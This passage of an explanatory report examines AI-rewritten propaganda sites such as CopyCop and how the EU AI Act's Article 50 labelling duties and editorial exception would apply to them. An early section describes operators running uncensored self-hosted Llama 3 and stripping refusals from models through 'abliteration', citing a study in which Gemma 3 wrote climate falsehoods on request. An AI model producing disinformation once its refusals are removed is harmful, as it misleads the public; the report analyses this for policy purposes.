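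### Why the rules don't reach a self-hosted model

CopyCop's operators very likely made that switch when they moved to uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers. A downloaded model runs on the user's own computer, so the company that made it can't see or block requests. The company also can't recall the model, and later changes to its safety policy don't affect copies people already have.

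The model's files include any refusals it has learned, but users can remove them. One technique, *abliteration*, changes the model's internal numbers so that it stops refusing. This may not be necessary. Upravitelev and colleagues requested 170 short texts supporting climate falsehoods from each of two versions of Gemma 3, the ordinary one and an abliterated one, and neither refused any request. Gemma 2 had refused far more often in the earlier study, but the requests in that study were for full articles on different subjects, so the results don't show that Google weakened its safeguards.

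Meta's terms for Llama 3 forbid using it to create disinformation. To enforce them, Meta would have to identify the user and sue in a court the user can't ignore. Zugecova and colleagues note that no authority can effectively monitor how people use open models.

Company rules can still make propaganda more expensive. An operator who switches from a commercial service to their own model has to pay for servers, as the GRU reportedly did for Dougan, and find someone who can run the model. CopyCop's articles may also have become sloppier after it made that switch. These drawbacks matter more to a small group of volunteers than to an operation with state funding, and they will shrink if open models keep improving.

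### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires people to disclose some uses of AI. Article 50 gives separate duties to *providers*, who develop AI systems and offer them or put them into use under their own name, and *deployers*, who use them for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A newspaper that builds its own rewriting tool can be both.

Providers must add machine-readable marks to generated text. Deployers must tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated text "published to inform the public on matters of public interest", as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) put it. The guidelines are the Commission's non-binding interpretation of the law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

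Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. But providers whose systems were on the market before that date had until 2 December to add the marks, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. This extension came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It did not cover publishers' duty to inform readers, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS also notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

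The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in June (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that don't follow the code must show that they meet the marking and labelling duties in another, equally adequate way, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and the EU's AI Office enforces the rules for the systems it supervises. A publisher that fails to label its text risks a penalty of 3 per cent of turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*.

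The guidelines interpret "public interest" broadly. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists politics, public administration, justice, health and consumer safety, and cultural, financial and scientific developments that are open to public debate. If Millbrook were in the EU, a story about its council closing a library would surely qualify. Copying sites also publish plenty of celebrity gossip, and some of that probably wouldn't qualify.

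### The exception for edited text

A publisher doesn't need a label if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" (the Act's words, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons) and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A quick proofread is therefore not enough to exempt an anonymous website.

William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* describes the Commission's strict reading of the exception. Reviewers must examine the substance of the text and check its facts, and an automatic check doesn't count. The public must be able to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility. The exception no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the story.

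Redazione Zero, the Italian newsroom whose publisher sets rules but doesn't approve stories before they appear, would therefore probably have to label its political news. A newspaper that checks every rewrite against its source could leave off the label. One that checks only a sample would struggle to claim the exception for stories that nobody checked, even if the sample contained no errors.

The exception makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers that nobody has taken responsibility for the text, but less sense if it is meant to tell them how a story was written, since one of two equally machine-written stories can go unlabelled. The exception also doesn't ensure that unlabelled stories are fair. An editor could check every fact in the slanted Millbrook story, approve "axe" and "offered only", and legally publish it without a label.

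The duty to add machine-readable marks has a separate exception for systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of the text they are given. A tool that corrects commas should qualify. The maker of a paraphrasing tool could argue that a faithful rewrite also keeps the meaning, but the same tool might produce the version that changes "extra" evenings to "fewer".

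Marks are also easier to lose in text than in a picture. Copying plain text drops any mark stored in the original file, and paraphrasing with a second model can disrupt a pattern hidden in the choice of words. According to PPC Land, the marks should record that AI made the content, not who requested it, so even an intact mark wouldn't identify the operator of a propaganda site.

### Who would label their stories?

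The law applies to publishers outside the EU if they expect people in the EU to read the text. In principle, it therefore covers CopyCop's sites aimed at French readers. Web hosts and social media platforms that only distribute other people's text are not deployers, although the Commission encourages them to preserve any marks.

| Publisher | What Article 50 requires | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
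| Newspaper whose editors fact-check every rewrite | No label if someone identifiable takes responsibility | Unlabelled rewrites |
| Automated newsroom in the EU | A label on public-interest stories | Labels, or a proper review |
| Content farm abroad that wants EU readers | The same label | Labels only if ignoring the law becomes expensive |
| CopyCop | The same label | No labels |
| Private person sharing a rewrite with friends | Nothing | No label |

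Enforcement could probably have the most effect on content farms. They need advertising money, and Brewster and colleagues found advertisements for 55 large companies on 15 of the 37 copying sites they examined. If advertisers refused to pay sites that ignored the law, those sites would have a reason to add labels. But advertisers would first need to know which sites were using AI, and when they buy through automated systems, they often have little idea where their advertisements appear.

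Regulators have less financial leverage over a state-backed operation. The EU had sanctioned Dougan for running fake news sites before the labelling duty took effect, so the threat of a further penalty is unlikely to make CopyCop label its articles. The operators of a site meant to look like a local newspaper also have an obvious reason not to tell readers that software wrote it.

Labelling laws could help sites that ignore them if readers come to expect labels on machine-written stories. Suppose someone reads 1,000 stories, 700 written by people and 300 rewritten by models. Editors have reviewed 200 of the rewrites, which therefore need no label. Another 50 carry a label, and the last 50 come from sites that ignore the law. Of the 950 unlabelled stories, 250 are machine-written, or about 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent of all the stories. A reader can therefore infer almost nothing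 from a missing label about how a story was written. Even if every site obeyed the law, 200 of the 900 unlabelled stories, or about 22 per cent, would still be rewrites.
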